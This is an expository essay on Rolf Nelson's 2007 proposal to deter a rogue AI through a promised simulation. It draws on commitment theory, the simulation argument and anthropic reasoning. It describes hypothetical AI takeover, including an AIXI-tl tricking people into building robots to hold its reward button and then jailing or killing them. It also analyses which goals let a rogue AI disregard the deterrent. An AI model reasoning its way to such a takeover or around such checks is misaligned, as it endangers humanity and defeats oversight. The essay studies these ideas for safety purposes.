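# The simulation argument and precommitment ideas behind Rolf Nelson's AI deterrence proposal

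## Nelson's 2007 promise and the older theory of credible threats

AI deterrence is a proposal for influencing a hostile artificial intelligence that does not yet exist and that nobody could overpower if it did. Rolf Nelson published it in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list of the 2000s about advanced AI and the far future. It combines an old idea from the study of bargaining and war, that people can gain by committing in advance to a later act, with a newer one from philosophy, that a thinker may be unable to tell whether its surroundings are real or a computer simulation. Nelson hoped to use a future Friendly AI, the list's term for a powerful AI that reliably acts for humanity's good, to restrain the hostile AI that might have been built instead.

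Nelson's message was titled "How to Deter a Rogue AI by Using Your First-mover Advantage", according to Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), a later essay that develops the idea. The web address Turchin gives for the message is in the SL4 archive's August 2007 folder.

For simplicity, Nelson considered only two futures. In one, somebody invents a strong Friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, somebody accidentally unleashes a Rogue AI (RAI) in 2040, whose goal is to perform a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. The RAI has absorbed the Internet and invented self-replicating nanobots, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson stipulated that nothing anyone does before 2040 can change the odds of either future. His proposal concerns what a person in 2007 can still do under those conditions.

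Nelson's answer was to make a public, credible promise. If the Friendly AI arrives, the person who made the promise will ask it in about 2050 to create a copy, called RAI*, of the Rogue AI (RAI) that might have existed. RAI* receives the beliefs, goals, inputs and observations that the original would have had, and it runs until it believes that it is about to decide whether to destroy mankind. If it goes ahead, its keepers shut it down before it finishes C. If it instead rewrites its code to become Friendly and calculates C harmlessly, they let it finish. An RAI that has read the Internet in 2040 will have read the promise and cannot be sure that it is not RAI* in 2050, so it may hold back. Nelson claimed a low but non-zero chance of success.

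Nelson added a second-order promise because he expected both AIs to be smarter than he was. In 2050 he would ask the Friendly AI which of the promises he could have made in 2007 would have worked best on a Rogue AI, and then act as if he had made that one. He saw some danger that the Friendly AI would secretly refuse to cooperate, and said he would try to keep it small.

The RAI can therefore doubt both that it is the copy and that anybody will ever make one. The probability it should assign to being simulated depends on the philosophy of probability. Whether anybody will make the copy is a matter of credibility, which strategists had been studying since the 1950s.

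### Threats, promises and binding oneself

Thomas Schelling, the American economist who did most to shape the subject, came up with the idea of commitment as a graduate student. He had been reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, but not the book itself, as he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. He then drew examples from five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations and wrote them up at Yale in "An Essay on Bargaining". The essay's paradoxical central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". It became the second chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, which Schelling (1980) reissued with a new preface.

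One of his examples is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The seller would take $16,000 rather than lose the sale. Both would accept any price in between, so logic alone does not settle the price. Suppose the buyer signs an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once he shows the seller the contract, he can get the house for $16,000, so he gains the whole $4,000 in dispute by making one of his own options worse.

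A negotiator can also commit himself by sending an agent who has no power to change the instructions, by stating his position before an audience whose trust he will need later, or by making himself unreachable before the reply comes. In each case he gives up some freedom, and this influences the other side only because they can see that he has given it up.

Schelling defined a threat as an announcement that, if a certain thing happens, the threatener will do something he would then prefer not to do. Such devices are needed because of that preference. If he would want to do it anyway, he is only giving a warning. Promises have the same difficulty, since someone who has made a promise may gain nothing by keeping it once the other side has performed. Schelling pointed out that being open to lawsuits, though it looks like a burden, is an asset to a corporation because it lets others rely on the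 corporation's promises.

Unlike a promise, a threat that works never has to be carried out. Nelson's offer combines a threat to unplug the simulated Rogue AI with a promise to let it finish its calculation, but neither follows the usual pattern. Either would be carried out only in the future where the Friendly AI came first and there was no Rogue AI to deter. In the future where deterrence matters, there is no Friendly AI to run the simulation. The person who made the promise therefore never learns whether it would have worked, and has to spend computing resources on the simulation either way.

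Nelson's proposal resembles Schelling's work and shares its vocabulary of deterrence, credibility and first-mover advantage, but any debt to Schelling is undocumented. Those terms were common in economics and in writing about nuclear strategy by 2007, and neither the SL4 message nor the blog posts in which Nelson developed it cite Schelling. The posts name Nick Bostrom, who devised the simulation argument; the AI theorist Marcus Hutter; and Wei Dai, a writer on probability and decision theory. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a post of 29 December, Nelson adds the philosopher Adam Elga, whose paper on a similar case he noticed after publishing his own idea.

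### Selten's test, applied to 2050

Schelling described how people make threats believable. In 1965, the German economist Reinhard Selten gave the standard test for whether a threat is believable. A plan passes if every step is still the best choice for the person who must take it when the time comes, even in situations the plan was meant to prevent. Game theorists use the term "subgame-perfect equilibrium" for a set of plans that passes this test. To apply the test, one starts from the last decision and works backwards.

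In a later illustration, from 1978, Selten describes a chain store with a shop in each of several towns and a possible competitor in each. In any one town, if the competitor stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If it enters and the chain shares the market, each earns 2; if the chain starts a price war, each earns 0. The chain would like to threaten a price war, but once the competitor has entered, the chain earns more by sharing, so it will share. The competitor can work this out beforehand, so it enters.

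In Nelson's scenario, the last decision comes in 2050. The Friendly AI exists, no Rogue AI ever appeared, and the person who made the promise must decide whether to ask for the simulation. Running it would use computing power and might let RAI* escape. The machine it was supposed to deter would have acted in 2040, in a history that did not happen, and nothing anyone does in 2050 can affect it. A planner who considers only future consequences would therefore skip the simulation.

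Ten years earlier, in the other future, the RAI has read the promise and can reason as well as Selten. It sees that in 2050 the people of the friendly future would have no use for RAI*, so it concludes that they would not create one. The chance that it is a copy cannot be greater than the chance that copies exist. If it puts that chance near zero, it ignores the promise and takes the Earth. Somebody who foresees this in 2007 has no reason to make the promise.

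A little algebra shows where the reason for keeping the promise gets lost. Let *r* be the chance of the Rogue AI, *e* the chance that it gives way if it believes the promise, *L* the value of humanity's survival, and *c* the cost of the simulation, which falls due only in the friendly future. In 2007 a policy of promising and keeping the promise is worth having if

*r* × *e* × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *c*.

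If *L* is enormous and *c* is small, even a slight chance of success justifies adopting the policy. By 2050, however, the planner knows which future came about, so *r* is 0 and the left side is 0, but *c* remains. Each act of carrying out the policy is then a loss, even though adopting it was a good decision.

This is a worse position than that of a country whose nuclear threat has failed, which has been attacked and may strike back out of anger or to deter the next attacker. Whoever has to keep Nelson's promise in 2050 is living in the best available future and has no attacker to be angry with.

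*The Toxin Puzzle*, by the American philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983), bears on whether Nelson could simply make up his mind in 2007. In it, an eccentric billionaire places a vial of toxin before you that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money would be well worth a day's illness, but you don't have to drink the toxin to get it, because it will be in your account hours before the time for drinking comes. At midnight, however, you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have either received the money or lost it, and will have every reason not to drink. The puzzle is whether you can intend to drink the toxin when you know this.

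Kavka thought you could not, at least not just by deciding to. On his view, intentions depend on your reasons for the act, much as beliefs depend on evidence, and a reward for having the intention is not a reason for the act. The terms of the offer also forbid side bets, hypnosis and other arrangements that would give you a separate reason to drink. This rules out all of Schelling's devices and leaves you with only your resolve.

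Nelson's promise has the same order of events. The resolve comes in 2007, the benefit in 2040 and the unpleasant part in 2050. His promise is in a weaker position in one way, because Kavka's drinker has the money by the afternoon, while Nelson's promise-keeper knows that there was no benefit in his own history. But Nelson is free to use side bets. If he can find some outside reason for running the simulation in 2050, Kavka's difficulty goes away, and so does Selten's.

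### Nelson's answers

Nelson's first means of making his promise credible was publicity. In Schelling's theory, this works well if breaking a public promise harms the person who breaks it, but it is hard to see what that harm would be in 2050. The wronged party would be a machine that never existed and so could not seek redress. Other people might think less of those who broke a famous pledge, but they would share the friendly future and might be just as glad to avoid the expense of keeping the pledge.

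A single pledge also depends on one person's standing. Turchin, who is sympathetic to the idea, considers this its weak point. He notes that the RAI may not believe that Nelson will have access to a Friendly AI in 2050, that such an AI could model the RAI, or that anybody will build one. A more emphatic promise would not resolve these doubts.

In *Free will and future actions*, a post on his personal blog, Nelson (2008) held that people remain responsible for keeping their past promises, but he warned against "moral overconfidence", the belief that the Rolf of 2007 could infallibly determine what the Rolf of 2017 would do. Earlier that month he had publicly promised twenty years of straight-ticket votes to whichever of the Democratic and Republican parties did more by 14 January to restore the votes of Michigan's primary voters, at least where no viable third-party candidate was standing.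 He refused in advance to accept "vague and unenforceable promises" from the candidates, since they might break them. His own pledge was precise, but nobody can check whether he kept it because the ballot is secret. The AI promise extends twice as far ahead, to a world about which far less is known.

Nelson knew that a plan can fail because its maker will later lose interest in it. In a draft dated 2 October 2007 on his AI blog, he considered an AI that would profit from building a happier simulated copy of itself and looking after that copy for a long time. The AI gains from the plan only while it cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. Halfway through, the original would find out which it is and stop caring about the project. It foresees this, so it never begins. "Follow-through is a problem", Nelson wrote. His remedies resemble those in Schelling's chapter: the AI could hand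 control to a new AI that insists on maintaining the copy, or seal the copy in a self-sufficient pod in outer space or deep underground. Nelson later marked the draft as deprecated because he had come to think that this kind of AI does not work that way. The reasoning about follow-through still holds, and it applies equally to human beings in 2050.

A draft of 21 October partly binds the humans by similar means. Alice, who can build a Friendly AI, announces that she will design it to run the simulation. Once built, the machine will run the simulation whether or not any human still wants it to. This is Schelling's agent with fixed instructions, and it would pass Selten's test if Alice built the machine before she knew whether she needed it. In Nelson's story, however, she builds it after a coin toss has decided that she, and not her blundering rival Bob, gets to build the AI, and by then she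 is safe. If the simulation feature has any drawback for her, she has the same motive to leave it out as the promise-keeper of 2050 has to forget his promise, except that she faces the temptation when she designs the machine rather than when the simulation is due to be run.

Low cost was a better answer, and Nelson built it into the Open Promise, which he posted on 7 November 2007. This is a more careful form of the second-order promise, and "we" make it rather than one person. After the Singularity (the arrival of AI far beyond human ability), "we" will, if able, ask an advanced AI to examine the set of all candidate promises that meet certain conditions, to choose one of the best, and "we" will then fulfil it. If the set is empty, nobody owes anything. A candidate promise must meet these conditions:

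- Fulfilling it requires no action before the Singularity.
- It takes minimal resources, on the order of .00001 or less of what "we" then have. It requires nothing that society at that time considers blatantly unethical, and it excuses each individual from anything that he himself considers so.
- A public commitment to it, made now without knowing its text, raises expected utility for humanity and for those who commit, by a factor of .00001 or more.

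Nelson's example of a sufficient benefit is a drop in the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to less than 49.9995%. The AI is to prefer candidates with a larger gain and a smaller outlay, generally giving more weight to the gain.

Capping the resources the simulation uses makes the promise more likely to pass Selten's test, but does not guarantee that it will. Suppose that people in 2050 place some value *v* on keeping their word, for reasons of honour or habit. They run the simulation if *v* is greater than *c*. When *c* is one part in a hundred thousand of their resources, an ordinary attachment to old promises might be enough. Many people give up a larger share than that to honour the wishes of the dead, who can do nothing for them in return. But if *v* is zero, they skip the simulation however small *c* is. The argument therefore depends on the RAI forecasting, from what it can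 read in 2040, how people will feel about their promises after the largest upheaval in their history.

The ethical exemption makes the promise easier to keep, since nobody will have to choose between his word and his conscience. Nelson mentions that people may by then have rules against inflicting pain on simulated beings, and keeping the promise would not require breaking them. But if people come to think it wrong to create a thinking being in order to test it, or to switch one off, they can also drop the simulation of RAI* without breaking the promise. An RAI that expects such scruples will discount the threat accordingly.

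The condition about benefit is circular. A public commitment raises humanity's prospects only if Rogue AIs believe it. If they do, some candidate promise qualifies, the future AI selects it, and people are bound to carry it out, so the belief was sound. If Rogue AIs disbelieve all such commitments, no candidate built on deterrence does any good. The set of qualifying promises may then be empty, in which case nobody owes anything and the disbelief was sound too. The Open Promise is consistent with both outcomes, and nothing in its text ensures the good one. Schelling's house buyer avoids this problem because the forfeit of his $5,000 does not depend on what the seller believes.

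The open wording also makes the commitment less clear to the adversary. Schelling's commitments work because the adversary can see exactly what they are. Under the Open Promise, as under the second-order promise of August, the adversary has to work out what a Friendly AI would later choose. Nelson was relying on both machines being intelligent enough for this, and an RAI able to take over the planet might well manage the calculation. Still, the vague wording makes it easier to do as little as possible when the time comes to keep the promise.

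Nelson eventually listed this among the ways the scheme could fail, in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). An earlier list, published in December 2007, had six entries, all about the AI. For instance, it might destroy the world before considering the argument, or its makers might program it with the axiom that its world is real. In one entry on the 2012 list, nobody bothers to run the simulation, even if it would take few resources. Another describes a "credibility gap", in which endorsing the policy now has no effect on what people do after the Singularity. They might not want to follow through or, if the policy is vague, they might fulfil it in a trivial and maximally convenient way that achieves nothing.

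Nelson presents the gap as one scenario among several and does not say how likely he thinks it is or propose a new way to close it. His list also includes the opposite case, in which a Friendly AI follows a nonstandard decision theory and chooses to spend limited resources on deterrence, even against the wishes of the people around it in 2050. The 2007 promise would then be unnecessary, because the AI would run the simulation anyway.

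## The simulation argument and the question of which observer one is, 2001 to 2005

Even if the RAI is certain that the people of 2050 would keep Nelson's promise, it still has to decide how likely it is to be RAI*. Research cannot settle this, because RAI* would find the same facts. Philosophers call a belief about who, where or when one is a self-locating belief. *Self-Locating Beliefs*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, illustrates the idea with Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can read his own biography and a detailed account of the library without realising that he is the man in the biography or that he is in that library.

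### Bostrom's count of minds

The first version of Bostrom's simulation argument dates from 2001. The published version, *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003), assumes that a computer would be conscious if it simulated a human brain in enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses. Bostrom estimates that simulating the mental history of all humankind so far would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (Multiplying his own inputs gives a figure about ten times higher, which doesn't affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate that entire history in a small fraction of a second.

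Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physical law allows, and he calls a simulation of its own past an ancestor-simulation. He argues that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

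The argument rests on a count. Let f_P be the fraction of human-level technological civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, N the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and H the average number of individuals who live in a civilisation before that stage. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

f_sim = f_P N H / (f_P N H + H) = f_P N / (f_P N + 1).

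H cancels because each simulation repeats a whole history. If f_P = 0.01 and N = 1,000, one in every hundred civilisations becomes posthuman and runs a thousand simulated histories. There are then 1,000 simulated histories for every 100 real ones, so f_sim is 10/11, or about 0.91. Bostrom then splits N into f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running such simulations, and N_I, the average number that the interested ones run. N_I is enormous by his estimates of computing power, so f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is close to 0, which gives the three alternatives.

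The formula contains a mistake, which Bostrom and Kulczycki reported eight years later in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011). H cancels only if the civilisations that run simulations had about as many people beforehand as those that never do. If each of the 99 failed civilisations in the example had a thousand times as many people as the successful one, only about 1% of people would live in simulations. One repair is to assume that populations do not differ by an astronomical factor. The other is to count only people at a particular point in history, such as the person whose birth was the billionth closest to the invention of the first 1 MHz processor, since each history contains just one such person. Nelson's scenario already has this feature, because each history or simulation contains one AI that is about to decide whether to destroy mankind.

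To get from the count to a belief, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x.

If you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about whether your own experiences are more likely to be simulated or not, your credence (Cr), or degree of belief, in the hypothesis that you live in a simulation (SIM) should be x. Bostrom compares this to a stretch of junk DNA that a fraction x of the population carry and that has no noticeable effects. Until you have a test, your credence that you carry it should be x. He also points out that if most people live in simulations and everybody bets that they do, most people win.

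Near the end of the paper he considers how this might affect conduct. Simulators could reward or punish the people in their simulations, perhaps on moral grounds, and nobody could be sure of living at the basement level, outside any simulation. So "even the basement civilization may have a reason to behave ethically", which would give everyone else more reason to do so. This is close to Nelson's idea, since the basement civilisation, like the original RAI, is real but behaves well because it cannot rule out being simulated.

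But the simulators in Bostrom's passage promise nothing, and it is hard to guess what they want. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) recounts the economist Robin Hanson's conclusion that people who may be living in a simulation should, other things being equal, live more for today, be more entertaining and care less about others. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) considers Hanson's points weak and recommends brushing one's teeth and being kind to people and animals, as one should anyway. He still thinks the argument is basically sound and gives a "substantial probability" to our living in a simulation, but he doesn't give a figure. Nelson's promise would remove much of the guesswork by giving the RAI a simulator with a known purpose and a published rule for rewards.

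### Weatherson's objections

The philosopher Brian Weatherson was willing to accept the count but rejected the step from it to the belief that one is probably simulated. In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), he tries five readings of the indifference principle and finds that none supports Bostrom's conclusion. His main example is a rational person, Rat, who stubbed her toe last night while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about the simulation argument, and who is practically certain that nobody else has had quite that experience. Weatherson defines a "suman" as anyone who is either a human with that experience or a simulated person without it.

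Hardly anyone has had the experience, so nearly all simulated people are sumans. If more than 90% of people are simulated, then under the principle Rat should be more than 90% confident that she is simulated and, by the same reasoning, more than 85% confident that she is a suman. She should therefore be at least 75% confident that she is both. But a simulated suman is by definition someone who did not have the experience, so Rat would have to be at least 75% confident that she did not stub her toe in that way, even though she knows that she did.

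The natural reply is that "suman" is a trick category and that Rat knows something relevant to whether she is a suman. Weatherson answers that one can define "human" in terms of "suman" and the stubbed toe as easily as the other way round, so no purely formal rule will exclude trick categories.

Weatherson also objects that a human may have evidence that a simulated person lacks. When a human looks at a dagger, she sees a dagger, while her simulated counterpart sees only a simulated one. If evidence includes what people see, and not just how things seem to them, the human's evidence may show that she is human. She may be able to tell the difference even if the simulated person can't. In the discussion under the blog post *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004), Weatherson points out that a rock cannot distinguish its state from his, but he can tell that he is not a rock.

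Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, replied to both objections. According to his summary on the website *The Simulation Argument*, he held that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle and had neither given a sound argument against the correct reading nor addressed the arguments in its favour. One of those arguments applies to the dagger example. It considers a series of cases in which 98%, 99%, 99.9% and finally all people live in simulations. In the last case you can deduce that you live in one, and Bostrom finds it plausible that your credence should approach certainty gradually as the fraction rises. Someone who still trusts her eyes when the fraction is 99.9999% would have to jump from confidence that she is human to certainty that she is not when it reaches 100%.

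Weatherson's stubbed-toe example is not a problem for Nelson's proposal, because RAI* receives exactly the same observations as the original and has no private experience that distinguishes it. In the 2004 post, Weatherson called a principle restricted to beings with indistinguishable experiences "much more plausible", although he doubted even that one. The objection about seeing still applies. An RAI that reasoned this way might conclude that it was looking at the real Earth and ignore the promise. RAI* would reason the same way, and its keepers would shut it down.

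### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Adam Elga defended the restricted principle with a story that is the closest known forerunner of Nelson's proposal. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is on an impregnable moon base, about to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force writes to tell him that it has created a duplicate of him, Dup, who is in a replica of the base, reading the same letter and having the same experiences. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages, so he has no reason to doubt the threat, whereas Nelson's promise is weakest on credibility.

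Dr. Evil remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but so does Dup. Elga compares Dr. Evil to a man locked overnight in the trunk of his car who wakes at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he has forgotten the first awakening. The man cannot conclude that it is 1:00 just because he remembers no earlier awakening. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and should surrender.

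Elga wrote that he was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion. Nelson found the paper only after publishing his own idea. In *Adam Elga on deterrence*, he guessed that Elga's honest answer would be no if asked whether he himself would surrender. Nelson admitted that nobody could check this.

Elga's discomfort came from what he called a "brain race". Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same mental state as his own, that would be tortured if they surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that would be tortured if they did not surrender, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions more of his own. Nelson had listed a similar danger on 9 December, three weeks before his post on Elga, when he wrote that an AI might decide to create many simulated copies of itself.

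Elga did not simply assume that equal credence was right. He derived it from a case in which researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. When Al wakes, he should give heads a credence of 10%, and learning that he is Al should not change this. Elga's controversial premise is that heads should also stay at 10% if Al learns that one of two things is true: either he is Al and the coin landed heads (HA), or he is the duplicate and it landed tails (TD). With TA for being Al when the coin landed tails, the two conditional claims give

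P(HA) / (P(HA) + P(TA)) = P(HA) / (P(HA) + P(TD)),

so P(TA) = P(TD). If the coin landed tails, he is as likely to be Al as the duplicate. Because the coin is irrelevant to who he is, the same holds for heads.

To defend the premise, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two wakes up and the other stays in a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Elga says that whoever wakes has learned nothing relevant to the coin since Al went to sleep, and so should still give heads a 10% chance.

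Azhar, Guth and Namjoo consider this argument circular in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021, published in a journal in 2022). In the coma story the coin determines who wakes, so the sleeper's opinion about who he is affects what he should think about the coin. Suppose he would otherwise be 80% confident of being Al. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads should then be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. It stays at 10% only if he started at 50%, and Elga was trying to prove that he should start there. Elga replied by email that one could accept the premise without a defence if it had some appeal of its own. Azhar and his colleagues saw no such appeal, but they considered equal credence a reasonable default and agreed with Elga about Dr. Evil.

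It may be possible to justify the principle without the coin. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) treats the moon base and its replica as two laboratories in identical physical states. Swapping them changes nothing that should affect the occupant's credence, so he should give each location the same credence.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that no rule for assigning credences in plain duplication is rationally compulsory, and that the credences people choose just reflect their practical goals. In plain duplication both people wake and no chance event is left to settle which of them "I" am, whereas in the coma story an ordinary chance event determines who wakes. If the paper is right, an RAI that gave no credence to being RAI* would not be making an error.

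*Realism about the external world* (2026) discusses a view that removes the question of which observer one is. The view concerns Boltzmann brains, which are minds that random fluctuations in matter might form for a moment, complete with false memories. It holds that a thinker is a mental state that both the ordinary observer and the Boltzmann brain represent, rather than either of them. An RAI that accepted this would stop asking whether it was RAI*, but it would still have to predict whether a shutdown came next.

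### Copies in another world

Elga's principle does not cover RAI and RAI*. He states it for "centered worlds", each of which is a possible world (a complete way things might be) with one individual and one time picked out. Two centered worlds deserve equal credence if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals in them cannot tell their situations apart. Dr. Evil and Dup exist in the same possible world, but RAI and RAI* do not, because Nelson's two futures exclude each other and the original never existed in the one where the copy runs.

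Elga calls the version without the same-world condition the "ABSURD-CLAIM-THAT-I-DON'T-ENDORSE". If a brain in a vat has your experiences in some other possible world, that version would require you to be as confident that you are that brain as that you are who you think you are. The Sleeping Beauty puzzle shows the principle's limits. A woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she remembers no earlier awakening. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) points out that the principle makes the two tails awakenings equally likely, but does not make all three possible awakenings equally likely merely because they feel the same. The paper argues on other grounds for a credence of one third in heads.

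Bostrom's principle also leaves out the prior probability of each future, which the RAI needs to judge whether it is simulated. If only AIs in the RAI's position are counted, f_sim is 1 in the friendly future and 0 in the other, so the RAI would know whether it was simulated if it knew which future it was in. Nelson turned to these priors in October 2007.

Even with a prior, the answer depends on a further rule, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes two candidates. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer reasons as if she were drawn at random from a larger population of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, she treats her own existence as evidence for any hypothesis that makes it more likely.

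Suppose there is a 10% chance of the friendly future and that it would contain 100 copies of the RAI. These figures are illustrative, and neither they nor the calculation come from Nelson or the philosophers. Under the self-sampling assumption, if only AIs in this position count as observers, the number of copies doesn't matter. In either future, every such observer is an AI about to decide, so the RAI learns nothing from finding itself in that position, and its credence that it is RAI* is 0.10. The self-indication assumption multiplies the probability of each future by its number of such AIs. The friendly future gets 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the other gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the credence is 10/10.9, or about 0.92.

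The choice of assumption affects how many copies the deterrer needs to run. On the self-sampling assumption, with this way of counting, one copy deters as well as a million. On the self-indication assumption, the AI's credence that it is simulated is 0.10 with one copy and 0.999 with ten thousand.

The choice of population can also change the self-sampling result. If the RAI counts all observers, including humans, and the two futures have equally many, then being an AI in this position is about a hundred times more likely in the friendly future, and the credence is again about 0.92. If the friendly future has a hundred times as many observers, the credence drops back to 0.10, and with ten thousand times as many it is about 0.001. A friendly future might well be long and crowded, while the RAI's conquest would end human history, so the threat becomes weaker under this way of counting as humanity's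 prospects improve.

A credence of 0.10 that it is simulated could still be enough to deter an RAI. If the RAI goes ahead, it finishes its calculation, C, only if it is real, which has a probability of 0.90. It should hold back if it has a better than 90% chance of finishing C without doing harm.

### Goals that a simulation can satisfy

That comparison assumes that finishing C is worth as much to RAI* as to the original. A similar assumption is easy to accept in Elga's story, since torture hurts as much in a laboratory as on the moon. It is plausible for C too, because the first 400 decimal places are the same whoever computes them, and the Friendly AI's hardware actually carries out the steps. A calculation that RAI* finishes inside the simulation may therefore count as finished, unless the makers of the original specified, say, that the answer must appear on a particular machine.

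An AI that wants paperclips is different, because simulated paperclips may not count as paperclips. Conquering the Earth gets it many paperclips if it is real, but if it is a copy, nothing it does inside the simulation produces any. It should therefore act as if it were real, even if it assigns a probability of 0.999 to being a copy.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, in which somebody has predicted a person's choice, here by simulating that person. If the simulated person will be terminated whatever he chooses, and does not care what the real one gets, he should decide as if he were real. The keepers of a paperclip-making AI could change its calculation by making real paperclips, outside the simulation, whenever the simulated copy held back.

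Whether an AI can be deterred also depends on how much it wants. In a later book, Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for an AI that behaves in ways it expects simulators to reward, and *A testable framework for AI alignment* notes that he had in mind an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals. Nelson's RAI wants only 400 decimal places, which its keepers can easily supply. An AI that valued every further digit equally would be much harder to satisfy. Even if it assigned a 92% probability to being a copy, it would prefer an 8% chance of a planet's worth of computing power to the near-certainty of a hundred-thousandth as much.

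Nelson recognised part of this problem. His list of 9 December 2007 includes an AI whose goals refer explicitly to things "outside any simulation", and another with a standing aim not to let rewards or punishments manipulate it. He called the AIs in his first four entries irrational, by which he meant that AIs in their situation would on average achieve more of their goals if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. One of these four has a built-in axiom that its world is real. He did not extend that criticism to AIs with either of the two goals described above.

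## Nelson's own calculation for an idealised AI, October 2007

Bostrom's and Elga's principles do not give the RAI a prior probability for the friendly future or a way to weigh a copy there against an original elsewhere. An AI that follows an exact mathematical rule would have both, so Nelson chose such an AI and asked how it would treat an argument like Bostrom's. He posted the result, *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007), on his blog on 21 October and said it rests on "many unrealistic postulates".

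### An agent that weighs explanations by length

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that nobody could build. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares it to a chess computer that plays perfectly by working through every combination of moves. AIXI works through every possible action in every possible universe, where each universe is a computer program that produces what the agent observes. It discards the programs that contradict its observations, gives the rest a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI-tl is Hutter's version with limits on computing time (t) and program length (l). In Nelson's variant, the reward at each step is either 0 or 1, and the limits are fixed but can be arbitrarily large.

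If two programs, E1 and E2, both reproduce what the AI has observed, then

log₂ P(E1) − log₂ P(E2) = L(E2) − L(E1),

where L is the length in bits. A program that is one bit longer is half as probable, and one that is ten bits longer is 1,024 times less probable.

A program that explains an AI's observations must specify where the AI is in the world as well as the laws of physics. Nelson's programs contain laws of nature that the AI can compute, a string of random numbers to determine the outcomes of chance events, and instructions for finding the AI's input and output channels. They apply physics everywhere except inside the AI, whose outputs they take as given. Nelson assumes a world regular enough for AIXI-tl to settle on one such program, or on a few of about the same length.

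### The coin puzzle

In Nelson's thought experiment, Alice and Bob each offer to build a Friendly AI. Alice is a super-genius who will succeed, and Bob is a normal genius who will build AIXI-tl by mistake, but nobody can tell which is which until it is too late. A coin toss decides who builds, so the chance of a good outcome is 50%, and the puzzle is how to raise it.

If Bob wins, people at first ignore AIXI-tl's output while it reads everything they know. Once they start looking at the output, it tricks them into building self-maintaining robots that hold down its reward button, then jails or kills them so that they can't dismantle the robots. Nelson sets its expected reward from this at 1. In what he calls the "Grudgingly Friendly Outcome", it still seizes control and builds the robots, but it leaves people reasonable autonomy where doing so poses little risk to itself. He sets the reward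 for that at 0.999. He had hoped for more in August, when the RAI was supposed to rewrite its own code and become Friendly.

Before the toss, Alice announces that her Friendly AI will build an AIXI-tl and feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won. If this AIXI-tl does not leave people their autonomy, the Friendly AI will shut it off. An AIXI-tl therefore exists whichever way the coin lands. It has the same inputs in both cases, so it has the same beliefs and makes the same choice.

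| AIXI-tl's choice | Reward if Bob won | Reward if Alice won |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving people their autonomy | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Let *p* be AIXI-tl's credence that Alice won. Takeover is worth 1 − *p* and restraint is worth 0.999, so restraint is better if *p* is greater than 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the "Alice won" explanation can be about 10 bits longer than the "Bob won" explanation before the threat stops working.

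The two explanations share the same physics and the same history up to the toss, and specifying heads takes as many bits as specifying tails. They differ in how they locate AIXI-tl. Nelson suggests that the program could look for the first powerful AI ever to exist if Bob won, and for the second if Alice won, because her Friendly AI would have come first. He does not work out how many bits this adds.

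If it adds 5 bits, the odds that Alice won are 1 to 32, takeover is worth about 0.97, and AIXI-tl holds back. If it adds 15 bits, the odds are 1 to 32,768, takeover is worth about 0.99997, and AIXI-tl takes over. Alice can improve her position by asking for less. If AIXI-tl had to give up only a millionth of its reward to hold back, instead of a thousandth, the threat would work with a difference of up to about 20 bits.

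AIXI-tl's only goal is to receive a signal on its input channel. Alice's Friendly AI can supply that signal as well as Bob's robots can, so the difficulty with simulated paperclips does not arise here.

### Weight in place of a head count

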